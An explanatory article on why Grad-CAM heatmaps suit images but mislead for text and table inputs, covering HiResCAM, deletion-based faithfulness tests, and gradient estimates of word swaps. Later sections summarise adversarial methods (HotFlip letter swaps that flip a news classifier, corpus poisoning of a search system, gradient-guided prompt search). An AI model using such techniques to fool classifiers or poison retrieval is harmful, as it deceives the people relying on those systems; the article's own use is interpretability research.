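# Grad-CAM outside images: why class activation maps say little about words and table columns, and what is used instead

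## What Grad-CAM computes and why it suits images

Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping, or Grad-CAM, explains the output of an image classifier. For a picture and a class such as "tiger cat", it produces a heatmap that is hot where the image content raised the classifier's score for that class and cold elsewhere. It requires no retraining and no change to the network, so people can apply it to classifiers they didn't train. Researchers have since applied it to networks that classify sentences, sensor readings and rows of tables. Users of these networks usually want to know instead which word or column mattered and whether it raised or lowered the prediction. Whether a heatmap can show this depends on steps in the computation that cause few problems with photographs.

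### From pixels to a class score

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of pixels, with three numbers for each pixel. A convolutional neural network processes this grid with filters, which are small blocks of weights, say three by three, learned during training. Each filter slides over the grid, and at each position the network multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the products. The sum is large where the local pattern resembles the filter. Most networks then set negative sums to zero, an operation called ReLU (rectified linear unit). The results, arranged by position, form a new grid called the filter's feature map. A layer has many filters, so it produces many feature maps, or channels, and each filter in the next layer takes all of them as input.

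Between some layers, the network shrinks the maps by pooling, which replaces each small block of cells with its maximum or average. In VGG-16, a classifier from 2014, the last convolutional layer produces a stack of 14-by-14 feature maps from a picture 224 pixels wide. Further layers turn these maps into one number per class, called the class score, and the softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities.

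Each cell of a feature map depends on a patch of the input, its receptive field. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width for a network whose layers follow one another in a single line:

$$r_0 = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

Here $r_0$ is the width in pixels, $L$ the number of layers, $k_l$ the width of the filter or pooling block in layer $l$, and $s_i$ the stride of layer $i$, which is the number of cells the filter moves at each step. Two layers of filters three cells wide, both with stride 1, give a width of 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 pixels. If the first layer has stride 2 instead, the width is 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 pixels.

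Receptive fields widen quickly with depth. Araujo and colleagues computed widths of 212 pixels for VGG-16, 483 for ResNet-50 and more than 3,000 for Inception-ResNet-v2, which is far wider than the pictures these networks usually receive. Strictly speaking, then, a cell in the last feature map of a deep network depends on the whole picture. The cell can still be matched to a location, because pixels near the centre of its receptive field influence it through more paths and so carry more weight. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that this influence has a Gaussian shape and occupies only a fraction of the theoretical field.

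### CAM and Grad-CAM

The older method, class activation mapping or CAM, comes from Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. It works for networks with one particular ending. After the last convolutional layer such a network averages each feature map over all its positions (global average pooling), and a single linear layer multiplies each average by a weight and adds up the results:

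$$y^c = \sum_k w_k^c \,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} \;=\; \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\Big(\sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

In this formula $y^c$ is the score of class $c$, $A^k_{ij}$ is the value of feature map $k$ in row $i$ and column $j$, $Z$ is the number of cells in the map, and $w_k^c$ is the trained weight that connects channel $k$ to class $c$. Both sides add up the same products in a different order. The bracket on the right gives one number per cell, and the grid of these numbers is the class activation map. Its average is exactly the class score, because Zhou and colleagues set the constant term of the linear layer to zero. At the level of the last feature maps, CAM therefore accounts for the full score cell by cell, rather than only showing roughly where the evidence lies.

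For example, suppose a grid of two by two cells has two channels. Channel 1 has the value 4 in the top left cell, channel 2 has the value 2 in both bottom cells, and all other values are zero. The weights for "cat" are 1.5 and −0.5. Each channel averages 1, so the score is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. The map has 6 at the top left, 0 at the top right and −1 in each bottom cell. These four numbers also average 1, the same as the score.

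The drawback is that most classifiers of the time ended differently, with several fully connected layers, in which every unit takes input from every unit of the previous layer. Zhou and colleagues had to remove these layers and retrain the networks, which in most cases lowered classification performance by one or two percentage points. The drop was larger for AlexNet, whose error on the first guess rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, then fell to 44.9% when they added two convolutional layers.

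Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the restriction by putting a gradient in the place of the trained weight. The gradient of the class score with respect to one cell of a feature map is the rate at which the score would change if the value in that cell rose slightly and the other values in the layer stayed as they were. Backpropagation, the same procedure that computes gradients during training, delivers it for every cell of every channel in one pass. Grad-CAM averages these gradients over all positions, which leaves a single weight for each channel:

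$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\big(\partial y^c/\partial A^k_{ij}\big)}{Z}$$

It then multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds up the maps and sets negative cells to zero:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The result $L^c$ has as many cells as the feature maps, 14 by 14 in VGG-16. Bilinear interpolation then enlarges it to the size of the picture, filling each pixel with a weighted average of the nearest cells. The score $y^c$ is the value before the softmax, but any output with a gradient can be used, and Selvaraju and colleagues also drew maps for the words of image captions and for answers to questions about pictures. They took the feature maps from the last convolutional layer because its filters respond to parts of objects and its grid still preserves position. Filters in earlier layers respond to more local patterns, and maps from those layers located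 objects less well.

In a network of the kind CAM requires, differentiating the first formula gives $w_k^c/Z$ in every cell. The average is therefore also $w_k^c/Z$, so Grad-CAM reproduces the CAM map up to a constant factor, except that the ReLU sets negative cells to zero. For the grid above, the map before the ReLU is 1.5, 0, −0.25 and −0.25. In any other network, the gradient can vary by position. Averaging discards this variation, so the map can highlight the wrong part of the input.

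The ReLU also discards negative evidence. In the example, the bottom two cells counted against "cat" and the top right one had no effect, yet all three come out as zero. Selvaraju and colleagues justify this on the ground that negative cells probably belong to other classes in the picture, and their test supports them: without the ReLU, the error in locating objects rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. The loss doesn't matter for finding the cat, but it removes the answer for somebody who wants to know what counted against a loan application.

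### What the method takes from pictures

Enlarging the map to fit the picture makes sense only if each cell corresponds to a place in the picture. In a convolutional network it does, because each unit is connected only to a local neighbourhood. Weiler's *Convolutional networks & translation equivariance* describes a unit's location as the centre of its receptive field. Neighbouring pixels must also belong together, because one cell of a 14-by-14 map covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels in a picture 224 pixels wide, and interpolation spreads its value further. This loses little detail in photographs, where neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, as Dive into Deep Learning's *From Fully Connected Layers to Convolutions* points out. If one pixel in the block shows fur, most of the others do too. Thin objects are an exception. When Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM to help cut objects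 out of their backgrounds, it missed bicycles, and they suspect the coarse grid was the cause.

A single weight per channel makes sense only if a high value in that channel means much the same thing everywhere in the picture. A convolutional layer applies the same filters at every position, so a filter that responds to a whisker does so wherever the whisker appears. But Kayhan (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, shows that filters can learn to respond only at particular absolute locations by exploiting what happens at the image border, and large receptive fields extend this effect far into the picture. The assumption therefore holds approximately, which is probably good enough for the usual photograph of an animal or a vehicle.

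The last condition is that a person can recognise what is in the marked region, because a heatmap shows only where the evidence is. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to distinguish doctors from nurses with pictures from an image search engine, and it reached only 82% accuracy on a test set. The heatmaps highlighted faces and hair, and the people looking at them had to infer that the network was using gender. A count confirmed the gender bias in the search results, where 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses to the training pictures, accuracy on a more balanced test set was 90%.

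### Early tests of localisation and trust

Both groups first tested whether the heatmaps highlighted the right object. Zhou and colleagues drew a box around the largest connected region above 20% of the map's maximum and compared it with boxes drawn by people. After some tuning of how many boxes to submit, their best network had an error rate of 37.1% on the ImageNet localisation test when allowed five guesses, against 34.2% for an AlexNet trained on such boxes. A GoogLeNet trained on boxes had an error rate of 26.7%, so AlexNet is a somewhat weak baseline. Grad-CAM on an unmodified VGG-16 did about as well as CAM on a modified one, with error rates of 56.51% against 57.20% for one guess and 46.41% against 45.14% for five.

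Selvaraju and colleagues also ran two studies with people, using Guided Grad-CAM. This method multiplies the Grad-CAM heatmap by the image from guided backpropagation, an older method that traces fine detail in the pixels. In the first study, 43 crowd workers saw visualisations from pictures that contained two kinds of object and said which of the two the visualisation depicted. They were right in 61.23% of cases with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with guided backpropagation alone; guessing would give about 50%. In the second, 54 workers compared visualisations from VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet on pictures that both had classified correctly, and rated which network seemed more reliable on a scale from −2 to +2. The average rating favoured VGG-16 by 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and by 1.00 with guided backpropagation. Neither study tested the heatmap alone.

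One of the tests needed no human judgement, and it is the only one that bears directly on what the network computed. The researchers masked patches of 2,510 pictures, recorded how much the class score changed, and compared the resulting ranking of patches with the ranking in the heatmap. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.208 for CAM, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Grad-CAM did better than the older methods, but the agreement is still weak. Natural language processing appears in the paper only as a subject for future work.

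### Words, columns and what a reader wants to know

A language model or text classifier receives a sentence as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network looks up an embedding for each token, a learned list of often several hundred numbers, and stacks these lists into a matrix with one row per token. The matrix can be drawn as a greyscale image, but only its vertical direction is like space. The rows follow the order of the words, while the numbers within each row are in an arbitrary order, so it means nothing that two of them are adjacent.

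Tables lack even the one direction that text has. Their rows are examples and their columns are features, and Dive into Deep Learning's *From Fully-Connected Layers to Convolutions* notes that a modeller assumes no structure in advance about how the features interact. Numeric columns such as age enter the network as numbers, usually after rescaling. A categorical feature such as blood group must first be converted to numbers, either as a separate column of zeros and ones for each possible value or as an embedding like that of a word. Swapping two columns throughout the table loses no information, whereas shuffling the pixels of a photograph destroys the image.

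Readers also need different information when the input is text or a table. If a bank's model turns down an application, a heatmap over the left part of the row is useless to the applicant, who needs to know that three missed payments lowered the score. In a film review, "good" and "not good" differ by one short word, and a heatmap spread over five words doesn't show which of them mattered. Gradients also pose a problem because they measure the effect of small changes to the input, and no small change turns "Norway" into "Chile".

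### Attribution and the deletion test

Such a reader wants an attribution, which is a score for each input feature's contribution to one prediction. For text, Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes it as a list $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$, where the real number $a_i$ is the estimated importance of token $i$. A table has one such number per column. If the method preserves signs, a negative number can mark a feature that counted against the class.

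*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two ways an attribution can be good. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement can measure only plausibility, because a person who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and need no explanation. Better decisions by users do not show faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when it highlights words, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its output. Most of the early evidence for Grad-CAM, which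 came from comparisons with bounding boxes and from crowd workers' judgements, concerns plausibility in this sense.

The usual way to measure faithfulness is the deletion test: remove the features with the highest scores and see how far the prediction moves. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets on which people have marked the relevant passages, give it two forms. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that model $m$ assigns to its predicted class $j$ for the input $x$, let $r$ be the highlighted tokens, and let $x \setminus r$ be the input without them. Then

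$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

If a classifier gives a review a 0.90 probability of being positive, and this falls to 0.35 without the highlighted words and to 0.85 with only those words, comprehensiveness is 0.55 (0.90 − 0.35) and sufficiency is 0.05 (0.90 − 0.85). A faithful attribution should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency, because low sufficiency means the highlighted words alone nearly preserve the prediction. Both scores depend on how many tokens count as highlighted, so DeYoung and colleagues also average them over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. They took this idea from a test for image heatmaps that removes regions of pixels in order of importance.

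Their results on film reviews illustrate how plausibility and faithfulness can differ. They scored words for one classifier using attention, the weights the network uses to combine tokens, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's predictions on altered copies of the input.

| Scores for film reviews | Agreement with human highlights | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
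|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention agreed with the words people had marked much better than LIME did, but deleting LIME's top-ranked words changed the prediction more. In more recent work on pairs of interacting text spans, Sun found a similar trade-off between comprehensiveness and agreement with human annotation.

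The deletion test also has weaknesses. Nobody would write a review with its strongest words cut out, so the model may react to the oddity of the input as much as to the missing evidence. Sun adds that a deletion can remove useful context along with the target, and that each such test probes only one kind of dependence between explanation and prediction. Any list of scores also assumes that the parts of the input contribute independently, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg point out but do not endorse. Suppose a review contains both "dreadful" and "awful", and either word is enough for a negative verdict. Deleting one of them changes almost nothing, so a test that removes one word at a time would make both seem unimportant. With tables, a model that expects an age cannot accept a blank, so the tester has to substitute another age, and the measured effect depends on which one.

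## Averaging the gradient over positions

Grad-CAM's single weight per channel is accurate when the network uses the channel in the same way everywhere. But a channel may raise the score in one place and lower it in another, and the average is then wrong for both. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, showed that Grad-CAM can therefore highlight locations that the model did not use. In photographs, averaging often just makes the heatmap too wide, but in a sentence or a table row it can leave the map blank or mark the wrong word.

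### Keeping the gradient at each position

Multiplying a feature map by a single number can only rescale it or flip all its signs. Each channel's share of a Grad-CAM heatmap therefore has the same pattern as the feature map, whatever the gradient was at individual positions. Draelos and Carin drop the averaging. Their method, HiResCAM (High-Resolution Class Activation Mapping), multiplies gradient and activation cell by cell and then adds up the channels:

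$$H^c_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\, A^k_{ij}$$

The symbols mean the same as in the Grad-CAM formula. Both methods need the same gradients, so HiResCAM takes no more computation than Grad-CAM. For display, Draelos and Carin set negative cells to zero and rescale the rest to between 0 and 1, as is usual with Grad-CAM.

For one kind of network they prove that this product is exactly right. Suppose a single fully connected layer computes the class score directly from the last feature maps. Each channel then has a separate weight at every position:

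$$y^c = b^c + \sum_{i,j}\sum_k w^c_{k,ij}\,A^k_{ij}$$

The gradient of the score with respect to $A^k_{ij}$ is $w^c_{k,ij}$, so the HiResCAM value of a cell is $\sum_k w^c_{k,ij}A^k_{ij}$, which is the amount the cell contributes to the score. The value is positive if the cell raised the score and negative if it lowered it. The values of all cells plus the constant $b^c$, which is the same for every input, add up to the score. Draelos and Carin compare this to linear regression, where the products $w_1x_1$ and $w_2x_2$ explain one prediction.

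Grad-CAM puts the channel's average weight $\bar w^c_k$ in the place of $w^c_{k,ij}$. Apart from a constant factor and the removal of negative cells, the total it gets wrong is

$$\sum_{i,j}\sum_k \big(w^c_{k,ij}-\bar w^c_k\big)A^k_{ij} = Z\sum_k \mathrm{Cov}\big(w^c_k, A^k\big)$$

where $Z$ is the number of cells and Cov the covariance over positions. The error is large when filters respond most strongly at the positions where the final layer gives them unusually high weights. Even where the covariance is zero, individual cells can be wrong.

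If a network averages each feature map before the final layer, as CAM requires, the gradient is the same at every position in a channel. HiResCAM, CAM and Grad-CAM therefore produce the same map, up to a constant factor. Draelos and Carin list ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet among the networks built this way, so for much of image classification the choice between the methods makes no difference at the last convolutional layer.

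Grad-CAM and HiResCAM agree when a network pools directly after its last convolution, even if further layers follow the pooling. In *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models*, Bhavikatti and Stamp (2026) turned the bytes of malicious programs into images and trained a network to recognise 17 malware families. The two heatmaps differed by only 4 × 10⁻⁸ on average in the examples they compared. They attribute this to the small size of the last feature map, 7 by 7 cells. But their network pools directly after the last convolution, so the two maps must be identical whatever the size of the feature map, and the remaining difference is presumably rounding error.

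### Tests on pictures

Draelos and Carin compared Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs in which people have outlined 20 kinds of object. They trained variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 on 7,087 pictures. In both models, they replaced the average pooling with a fully connected layer over all positions, because the two methods would otherwise have produced the same heatmaps. On 1,449 further pictures, they measured how far each heatmap lay from the locations the model had used. HiResCAM's distance was 0 for every class, while Grad-CAM's mean distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes, both extremes occurring with the ResNet variant. HiResCAM's zeros follow from the proof, which equates the locations used with the HiResCAM map, so the test only measures how far Grad-CAM departs from HiResCAM.

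When they compared the heatmaps with the traced outlines instead, Grad-CAM scored slightly higher. The overlap between heatmap and outline, as a share of the area covered by either, was 31.8% against 29.1% for the ResNet variant and 29.4% against 28.9% for the DenseNet variant. Draelos and Carin argue that such overlap can't measure faithfulness, because a network may recognise a train by its tracks, and a faithful heatmap should then mark the tracks.

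They also showed 250 pairs of heatmaps to 42 crowd workers without telling them which method had produced each map. Five workers answered each question about each pair. The workers more often judged the Grad-CAM highlight to be bigger in 16 of the 20 classes, smoother or rounder in all 20, and more focused on the named object in 18. For sofas, 80% of answers on focus favoured Grad-CAM and 13% HiResCAM. Potted plants were an exception on size, with 68% of answers calling the HiResCAM highlight bigger and 22% the Grad-CAM highlight. So people mostly preferred the map that reflected the computation less closely, much as Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between plausibility and faithfulness would lead one to expect. Researchers have nonetheless continued to judge such methods by eye. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) notes this of two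 earlier adaptations to networks that label every pixel, one of which uses element-wise products.

A more independent test needs a network with a known blind spot. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built one from VGG-16 by permanently zeroing all weights that connect the bottom nine of the 14 rows of the last feature maps to later layers. The lowest 24% of the picture therefore could not affect the score. The right class was still among the network's top five guesses for 87.0% of pictures, against 90.4% without the block. The researchers then made two sets of 100 pictures with one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the blocked part.

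The strength of a heatmap here is the square root of its summed squared values. For Grad-CAM, the strength within the blocked part was 22.7% of the strength of the whole map on one set and 21.6% on the other. A uniform map would have scored about 49%, so Grad-CAM favoured the visible part, but it also highlighted an animal that had no influence on the output. Six other methods that use one weight per channel also highlighted the blocked part, with values from 18.5% to 55.8%. HiResCAM scored 0.0%, because the gradient is zero wherever the connection is missing.

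Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that, in a simple untrained network with more than 20 filters and the lower half of the picture blocked, the expected Grad-CAM value is positive wherever the picture isn't blank, including in the blocked half. The proof assumes random weights, so the experiment on a trained network is better evidence. That experiment also revealed a fault in HiResCAM. Its enlarged map was blank over 61% of the picture, although the part the network could not use was only 24%. Cells in the upper rows of the feature map have receptive fields that extend further down the picture, but HiResCAM assigns each cell's contribution to the cell's own location. Its guarantee therefore holds for cells of the feature map but not for individual pixels.

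Brosolo, Vinod P. and Conti (2025), in *Through the Static*, also used pictures made from malware, and tested whether the heatmaps helped another classifier. They used heatmaps from pairs of convolutional networks to mask the areas that the networks had used little, then trained a vision transformer on the rest. On one collection, the transformer's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.803 without masks, 0.808 with Grad-CAM masks and 0.892 with HiResCAM masks from the same pair. HiResCAM masks gave the higher F1 score in five of six such comparisons. It is hard to credit the averaging step alone, because the masks came from EfficientNetB0, DenseNet121 and ResNet50, and the two methods are equivalent in standard DenseNets and ResNets. Either these networks had non-standard final layers, or something besides averaging made the heatmaps differ.

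### Two columns of a table

Position matters more in a table than in a photograph. A whisker means much the same wherever it appears in a photograph, but a high number means opposite things to a lender depending on whether it is in the column for missed payments or the one for income. A network that slides a filter along the columns can account for this if its final layer has a separate weight for each position, as in the flattened architecture in Draelos and Carin's proof.

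Suppose such a network computes a score for "refuse the loan" from two columns. Its only filter is one column wide and produces an activation of 2 for missed payments and 1 for income. The final weights are 3 and −3, so the score is 3 × 2 − 3 × 1 = 3. Grad-CAM weights the channel by the average of 3 and −3, which is 0, so its map is blank. HiResCAM gives 6 for missed payments and −3 for income. These values add up to the score and show the applicant which column counted towards refusal and which against it.

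A blank map is obviously wrong, but averaging can also produce a plausible map that misleads. If the final weight for income is −1 instead, the score is 5 and the correct contributions are 6 and −1. The averaged weight is 1, so the Grad-CAM map is (2, 1). The applicant would conclude that income had counted towards refusal, half as much as the missed payments, when it had counted against refusal.

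Blank maps also occur with real networks. *Understanding Character Recognition using Visual Explanations Derived from the Human Visual System* (2021) points to a related cause: a negative averaged weight makes a whole feature map negative, and most negative where the filter responded most strongly, so removing negative values at the end can leave nothing. In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020), some Grad-CAM heatmaps were zero everywhere, and the researchers dropped those cases from their analysis, which a lender who owes every applicant a reason can't do.

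### Max pooling over words

Convolutional text classifiers often use max pooling over the whole sentence, which passes only each filter's largest activation to the next layer and discards its position. The gradient for each filter is therefore zero everywhere except at the position of the maximum, and averaging spreads it over all the words. Adaptations of Grad-CAM to text, such as Grad-CAM-Text, have to account for this pooling step.

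In a four-word review scored for the class "negative", a criticism filter has activations (0, 3, 2.9, 0), because the second word is "dreadful" and the third is "awful". A praise filter has activations (1, 0, 0, 2), for mild praise in the first word and stronger praise in the fourth. The score uses each filter's largest activation, with a weight of +1 for criticism and −1 for praise, so it is 3 − 2 = 1. Only the second and fourth words contribute to it.

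| | Word 1 (mild praise) | Word 2 ("dreadful") | Word 3 ("awful") | Word 4 (strong praise) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM before removing negatives | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.725 | −0.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 0 | 0.75 | 0.725 | 0 |
| HiResCAM before removing negatives | 0 | 3 | 0 | −2 |
| Fall in score when the word's activations are set to zero | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | −1 |

The HiResCAM row shows where the score came from. "Dreadful" added 3 and the strong praise subtracted 2, which together give the score. "Awful" gets a zero, but it would set the criticism filter's maximum if "dreadful" were removed. That maximum would drop only from 3 to 2.9, and the score would fall by 0.1.

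That small fall correctly measures how much the score would change without this one word, but that is a different question. Deleting one word at a time makes "dreadful" seem unimportant, although removing both harsh words lowers the score by 3, from 1 to −2.

Grad-CAM marks both harsh words almost equally, which may look to a person like the most sensible of the three answers. It does so without checking whether one word could replace the other. If the activation for "awful" were 1.5, Grad-CAM would still give it half the value of "dreadful", although removing it wouldn't change the score. The map is correct for a different network, one that averages each filter's activations instead of taking the maximum. With the same final weights, that network's score would be 0.725, and the first row of the table would divide it exactly among the words. Grad-CAM gives the same map for both networks,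 so a reader can't tell from it which computation took place.

### Evidence against the class

The last step of Grad-CAM sets negative cells to zero, and HiResCAM, as people usually display it, does the same. In the loan example with weights 3 and −3, this turns (6, −3) into (6, 0), which is then rescaled to (1, 0), so the income column looks irrelevant. The picture would be identical if income had contributed −5.9 and the score had been only 0.1, so the applicant would not learn how close the decision was or that a somewhat higher income might have reversed it.

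Selvaraju and colleagues included the step because they reasoned that negative cells in a photograph probably belong to some other object. A table row has no other object in it, and the columns that counted against the outcome are part of the explanation, as are words such as "not" in a text. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) points out that methods which keep only absolute or positive values cannot separate evidence for a class from evidence against it, and reports that the assumption of no negative evidence did not hold on the tasks it tested.

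Selvaraju and colleagues also proposed a way to show evidence against a class. They reverse the sign of the gradient and run the method again, which highlights regions whose removal should make the network more confident of the class. This variant still averages the gradient over positions. For the review, it gives (0.25, 0, 0, 0.5) and so marks the mild praise in the first word, although silencing that word has no effect. For the loan with weights 3 and −3, its map is blank, like the ordinary one. With HiResCAM, leaving out the last step and showing the signs is enough to reveal evidence against the class. Even then, each cell is a sum over channels, so strong evidence for and against the class at the same position can cancel out.

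### Hidden layers after the convolution

The proof for HiResCAM requires a single layer between the last feature maps and the score. Many networks have hidden layers there, with units that switch on or off depending on the input. The gradient then describes the effect of a small change that leaves every unit in its current state, which may differ greatly from the effect of removing an activation.

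One cell is enough to show the problem. Suppose its activation is $a$, and the score is

$$y = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a-1) - 2a$$

so that one hidden unit responds only when $a$ exceeds 1. At $a = 2$ the score is 3 − 4 = −1, and at $a = 0$ it is 0. The activation therefore lowered the score by 1. But the gradient at $a = 2$ is 3 − 2 = 1, and HiResCAM assigns the cell 1 × 2 = +2. The sign is wrong, and the missing −3 comes from the hidden unit's threshold. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a method called FullGrad that adds the contributions of such constants, so that the total matches the score. In a fully connected layer, however, a constant has no position of its own on the map.

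Part of the guarantee still holds, because a cell that is cut off from the score always has a gradient of zero. This is why HiResCAM stayed blank in Taimeskhanov and colleagues' blocked region even though their network had three fully connected layers. The amounts and signs in the other cells are no longer guaranteed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls Grad-CAM's averaging a known failure and credits HiResCAM with restoring faithfulness, which overstates what HiResCAM guarantees for networks of this kind. In 2020, Draelos and Carin themselves knew of no gradient-based method with such a guarantee for every architecture, and for sensitive applications they recommended HiResCAM only with networks that end in one fully connected layer. People also apply element-wise products to transformers, which usually have many nonlinear layers between a word's embedding and the score.

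## Words and categories as inputs

Hidden layers are one reason a gradient can give a wrong estimate of the effect of removing an input. Words and categories add another, because they cannot change slightly, as a pixel's brightness can. They can only be kept, removed or replaced, whereas the gradient describes the effect of small changes to the numbers that represent them inside the network.

### From a word to a gradient

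A text network stores the embeddings of all its tokens as the rows of a matrix and looks up row 7 for token 7. Picking a row has no gradient, since there is no row 7.01. *ADAPT* (2026), a method for composing prompts that reveal what parts of a language model respond to, describes the usual way around this. Looking up a row gives the same result as multiplying the matrix by a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 in the token's place, and multiplication does have a gradient. If $x_v$ is the entry for token $v$ in the one-hot vector, $e_v$ the embedding of that token, and $g$ the gradient of the score $y$ with respect to the embedding now in the text, then

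$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_v} = g \cdot e_v$$

The vector $g$ points in the direction in which the score rises fastest. Usually no word lies in that direction, because a space with hundreds of coordinates has far more directions than a vocabulary has words. In *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018) trained a sentiment classifier and a grammatical error detector on embeddings shifted along the gradient of the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. They then searched for the word whose direction from the original best matched the shift. For the wrongly used word "practise" it was "UNFORTUNETELY", and for the marker that ends a sentence it was "Analyze". According to Sato and colleagues, the shifts "barely matched" the direction of any existing word.

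When Sato and colleagues allowed only shifts composed of directions towards real words, the results became readable. The strongest shift in a positive review led from "better" to "worse", and another led from "practise" to "play", which was the right correction. The error rate on film reviews was 6.08% with this restriction and 6.12% without it, so the restriction did not reduce accuracy there. However, the readable and unreadable replacements come from two example sentences, and they do not report how often each kind occurs.

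### A category with one number

Suppose a table has a colour column, and the network gives each colour a one-number embedding $e$: 1 for red, −1 for green and 3 for blue. The score is $e^2$, so a red row has a score of 1 and a gradient of $2e = 2$. Multiplying this gradient by another colour's embedding minus red's gives a first-order estimate of how much the score would change if that colour replaced red.

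| Swap from red to | Distance | Predicted change in score | True change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | −2 | −4 | 0 |
| Blue | 2 | +4 | +8 |

The gradient predicts that green would lower the score by as much as blue would raise it. But green makes no difference, and blue has twice the predicted effect. Both predictions are 4 too low, because

$$e^2 - 1 = 2(e-1) + (e-1)^2$$

and the gradient accounts only for the first term on the right. The second term is the squared distance, which is harmless for small steps. If $e$ were the brightness of a pixel, raising it from 1 to 1.01 would add 0.0201 to the score, and the gradient would predict 0.02. Colours offer no step that small.

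For any smooth function, the error equals half the squared distance times the curvature at some point between the two inputs. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) derives a similar bound for the effect of tokens on a language model's output. ReLU networks have no curvature between their thresholds, so their error comes from the thresholds a swap crosses, like the one that reversed a sign in the HiResCAM example.

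### Estimating word swaps

The best-known use of such estimates comes from Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, who wanted to fool text classifiers. They write a swap from token $a$ to token $b$ as a vector with −1 in the place of $a$, +1 in the place of $b$ and zeros elsewhere. The estimated change in the loss $J$ is then

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_b} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_a} = \nabla_e J \cdot (e_b - e_a)$$

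where $\nabla_e J$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the current embedding. With the score in place of the loss, the colour example has a one-hot gradient of (2, −2, 6) for red, green and blue, and the differences from red are again −4 and +4.

HotFlip estimates the effect of every token swap at every position with one forward and one backward pass. As *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out, computing these effects exactly takes a forward pass for each swap, or almost a million passes for a text of 30 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,500. *AllenNLP Interpret* (2019), a software toolkit, includes HotFlip to show how a prediction would change if certain words were replaced, which an ordinary attribution doesn't show.

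HotFlip attacks worked very well when they swapped individual letters. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a report about Soweto changed a news classifier's prediction from "World" with 57% confidence to "Sci/Tech" with 95%. Ebrahimi and colleagues fooled this classifier on more than 90% of texts by searching for combinations of changes, even when they counted only errors made with at least 90% confidence. When they swapped whole words, they fooled a convolutional sentiment classifier on only 41 sentences, or 2%, largely because they allowed only replacements that were likely to preserve the meaning. Neither result shows how accurate the estimates were, since an attack needs only one successful swap among those it tries.

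Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024), in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, measured the accuracy of such estimates on a search system that compares embeddings of queries and passages. They ranked replacement words by estimated effect and by true effect. The estimate identified the best replacement 9% of the time and came within the top ten 58% of the time. With tens of thousands of tokens to choose from, this is far better than chance and very useful to an attacker, but the word with the highest estimate is usually not the one that would have changed the outcome most.

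Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, attribute the errors to distance from the starting token. Their method searches for glitch tokens, which a language model often cannot repeat correctly. It estimates effects only for the starting token's 32 nearest neighbours, then computes the true value for the eight most promising. In its first 1,000 guesses it found 10.5% more glitch tokens than earlier methods, but this result compares entire search procedures, so it doesn't isolate the gain from restricting estimates to nearby tokens.

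Other recent work also checks the gradient's estimates by running the model. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) uses the gradient to shortlist 50 replacements at each position, then runs the model on those. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the prompt search that *ADAPT* describes, draws candidates from a similar shortlist and keeps the one with the best measured result.

### Swaps among four letters

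DNA resembles a categorical table column more closely than text does, because each position has only four possible values. It is often practical to substitute all three alternatives at every position and rerun the model, which biologists call in silico mutagenesis. The measured changes in output can then be compared directly with those the gradient predicts.

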